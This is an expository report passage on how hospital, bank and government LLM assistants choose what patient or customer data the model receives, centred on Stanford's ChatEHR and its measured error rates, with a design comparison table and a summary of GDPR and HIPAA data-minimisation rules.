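In the pilots, some people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. The assistant cannot offer this, but the Government Digital Service is working on passing these users to the right department. The service is also experimenting with agents that act on a user's behalf. An agent that reads someone's tax record would need the same protections as the bank's, starting with the session identity.

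### ChatEHR loads as much of the record as the clinician asks for

Stanford Health Care's ChatEHR lets staff ask questions about a patient's electronic health record. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that it takes the user's identity and the patient from the record system she is already using. As Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe, the clinician then picks the types of data and the time range from a menu, and code fetches everything that matches. If *c* is her choice, the selected data are:

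S = h(u, D, c)

This resembles bounded parameters, except that a person fills in the values. The model's output does not affect S, but S can be very large. ChatEHR can handle a patient history of up to 20 million tokens. When a record is too long for one model call, code splits it among several and combines the results. A third of sessions used every available type of data. More than half included records from other health organisations, so the model often reads text that Stanford's staff did not write.

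Loading so much data slows queries down. Most took under 20 seconds, but those on larger records took up to 50. For complex patients, assembling the record accounted for over 95 per cent of the query time.

Clinicians need this breadth because their questions vary widely. Shah and colleagues sorted the queries into 849 groups of medical tasks, far more than the bank's eight handlers could cover. They also describe a case in which a pathologist had used almost 70 special stains on a lymph-node sample and still could not identify the cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from outside Stanford in the patient's record, which led to a definite answer. This is one user's testimony, but a programmer is unlikely to have anticipated the request.

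In that case, the clinician needed to ask an open-ended question, but the model did not need to control the retrieval. Code could load the whole record and leave the model to narrow it down to the relevant line. Model-led retrieval becomes more attractive when the record is too large or too expensive to load every time.

The platform also runs "automations", which apply a fixed prompt to a fixed set of data. Shah and colleagues find these effective when the instructions rarely change and staff can check the answers against known cases. Seven are in use, including one that looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. By July 2026, 60 per cent of the platform's usage came through the route that serves automated tasks and 40 per cent through the chat, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

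Setting the task in advance does not guarantee a useful result. In an early trial at an ear, nose and throat clinic, two-thirds of the summaries of new patients' histories were usable. In another trial, a tool drafted shift summaries for nurses, and only one in eight was usable. Both trials showed that the hospital needed custom data retrieval, and the nurses' tool also needed considerable work on its prompt.

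The most informative published result on the chat covers 719 summaries from the first three months after the launch. On average, each summary contained 2.33 claims that the record did not support, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half the summaries contained one such claim or none. The model already had instructions to use only the patient's notes, but these were not enough to prevent unsupported claims.

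Those counts are estimates, because a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each part of a summary with up to 200 passages from the record. It could have misjudged a claim or not been given the passage that supported it. A manual review of the earlier pilot found that many errors concerned the order of events, numerical values or who had done what. Code could have copied some of these values directly, as it does in Microsoft's shift-log pipeline.

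Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied an assistant built into the health records of an academic medical centre. Clinicians rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6 per cent. In the study's test period, they rejected about 39 per cent of the answers they rated. People may be more likely to rate a bad answer, and a rejection may concern style rather than accuracy.

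Unell and colleagues also trained a program to predict rejections before the assistant had answered. Its predictions were better when its input included the clinician's role and department as well as the question. The same summary may therefore suit a nurse but not a radiologist, so a hospital that replaced open questions with handlers might need several versions of each handler.

### Four systems compared

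ChatEHR has two rows because its chat and its automations select data differently:

| System | Who selects the data | What the model receives | What the model may say | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo | The bank's code, using the intent and entities from the model | The customer's message without its personal details | Only the intent and entities, which go to the bank's code | Usage counts, but no accuracy results with them |
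| CALM (Rasa) | Fixed flows, which the model can start or stop | The conversation and, for rewording, a prewritten reply | Commands, reworded replies and, if the company allows it, answers from a knowledge base | No error rates in the documentation |
| GOV.UK Chat | Search and ranking code, using the user's question | The question and passages of public guidance | An answer based on the passages, subject to a check | 90% accuracy; answers to 88% of questions within its scope |
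| ChatEHR, chat | The clinician, through a menu; code fetches the data | Her question and the chosen parts of one patient's record | An open-ended answer about that patient | 2.33 unsupported claims per summary |
| ChatEHR, automations | Developers, in advance | A fixed prompt and a fixed set of data | The result of one task | 81% positive feedback on hospice screening; no such figure for some others |

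The model does not write its own database queries in any of these designs. The designs differ more in what the model may write to users. Fargo's customers have no reason to expect an error and may act on one immediately, which is a good argument for not showing them any text written by the model. ChatEHR's users can check an answer against the record, and Stanford trains them to do so. Shah and colleagues worry that staff will check less as they grow used to the tool.

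The results don't show which division works best, because they measure different things: unsupported claims in medical summaries, incomplete answers about visas, and interactions at a bank. None of these organisations has published a test comparing two divisions of work on the same requests. Wells Fargo could run one without involving customers, by giving a model invented accounts and comparing its descriptions of them with the replies of the bank's assistant, Fargo.

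### What data protection law requires

Organisations also have a legal reason to limit what a model receives. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. UK law contains the same principle, called data minimisation. To explain why one month's card bill rose, a bank can more easily justify using six totals than years of statements. The word "adequate" also sets a lower limit. Totals that leave out a £195 refund may be too little data to explain the bill fairly.

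The article limits the data but does not specify who must choose them. A bank could comply with handlers, or with bounded parameters if the permitted range suits the purpose. A handler makes compliance easier to demonstrate because its query is a written list of the data used for one kind of request. The article does not forbid free querying, but this is harder to justify because nobody knows in advance what the model will read.

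In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) has a similar rule for health information. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, explains that hospitals and other covered organisations must take reasonable steps to limit the information they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Exceptions include disclosures to, or requests by, a health care provider for treatment, and disclosures to patients of their own information.

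A hospital can therefore send a patient's whole record to a specialist who is treating her, and the minimum-necessary rule does not limit what the patient herself may see. The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests, but not uses, such as a doctor reading a record inside her own hospital. For uses, the hospital must identify in its policies which staff need which kinds of information. It may give doctors and nurses involved in treatment the entire record if the policies state this explicitly and include a justification. The hospital does not have to review each use.

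This allows ChatEHR's broad selection of data when a clinician is treating a patient. Another Stanford automation reviews billing accounts, which is not treatment, so the hospital has more reason to restrict it to a fixed set of data.

For routine disclosures and requests outside the exceptions, HHS accepts standard protocols that limit the information to what each type requires. Non-routine disclosures and requests need individual review against criteria set in advance. A hospital could implement this in software by writing handlers for the routine cases and having staff approve the rest. The guidance dates from 2002 and 2003, before hospitals used language models, and does not require this or any other design.
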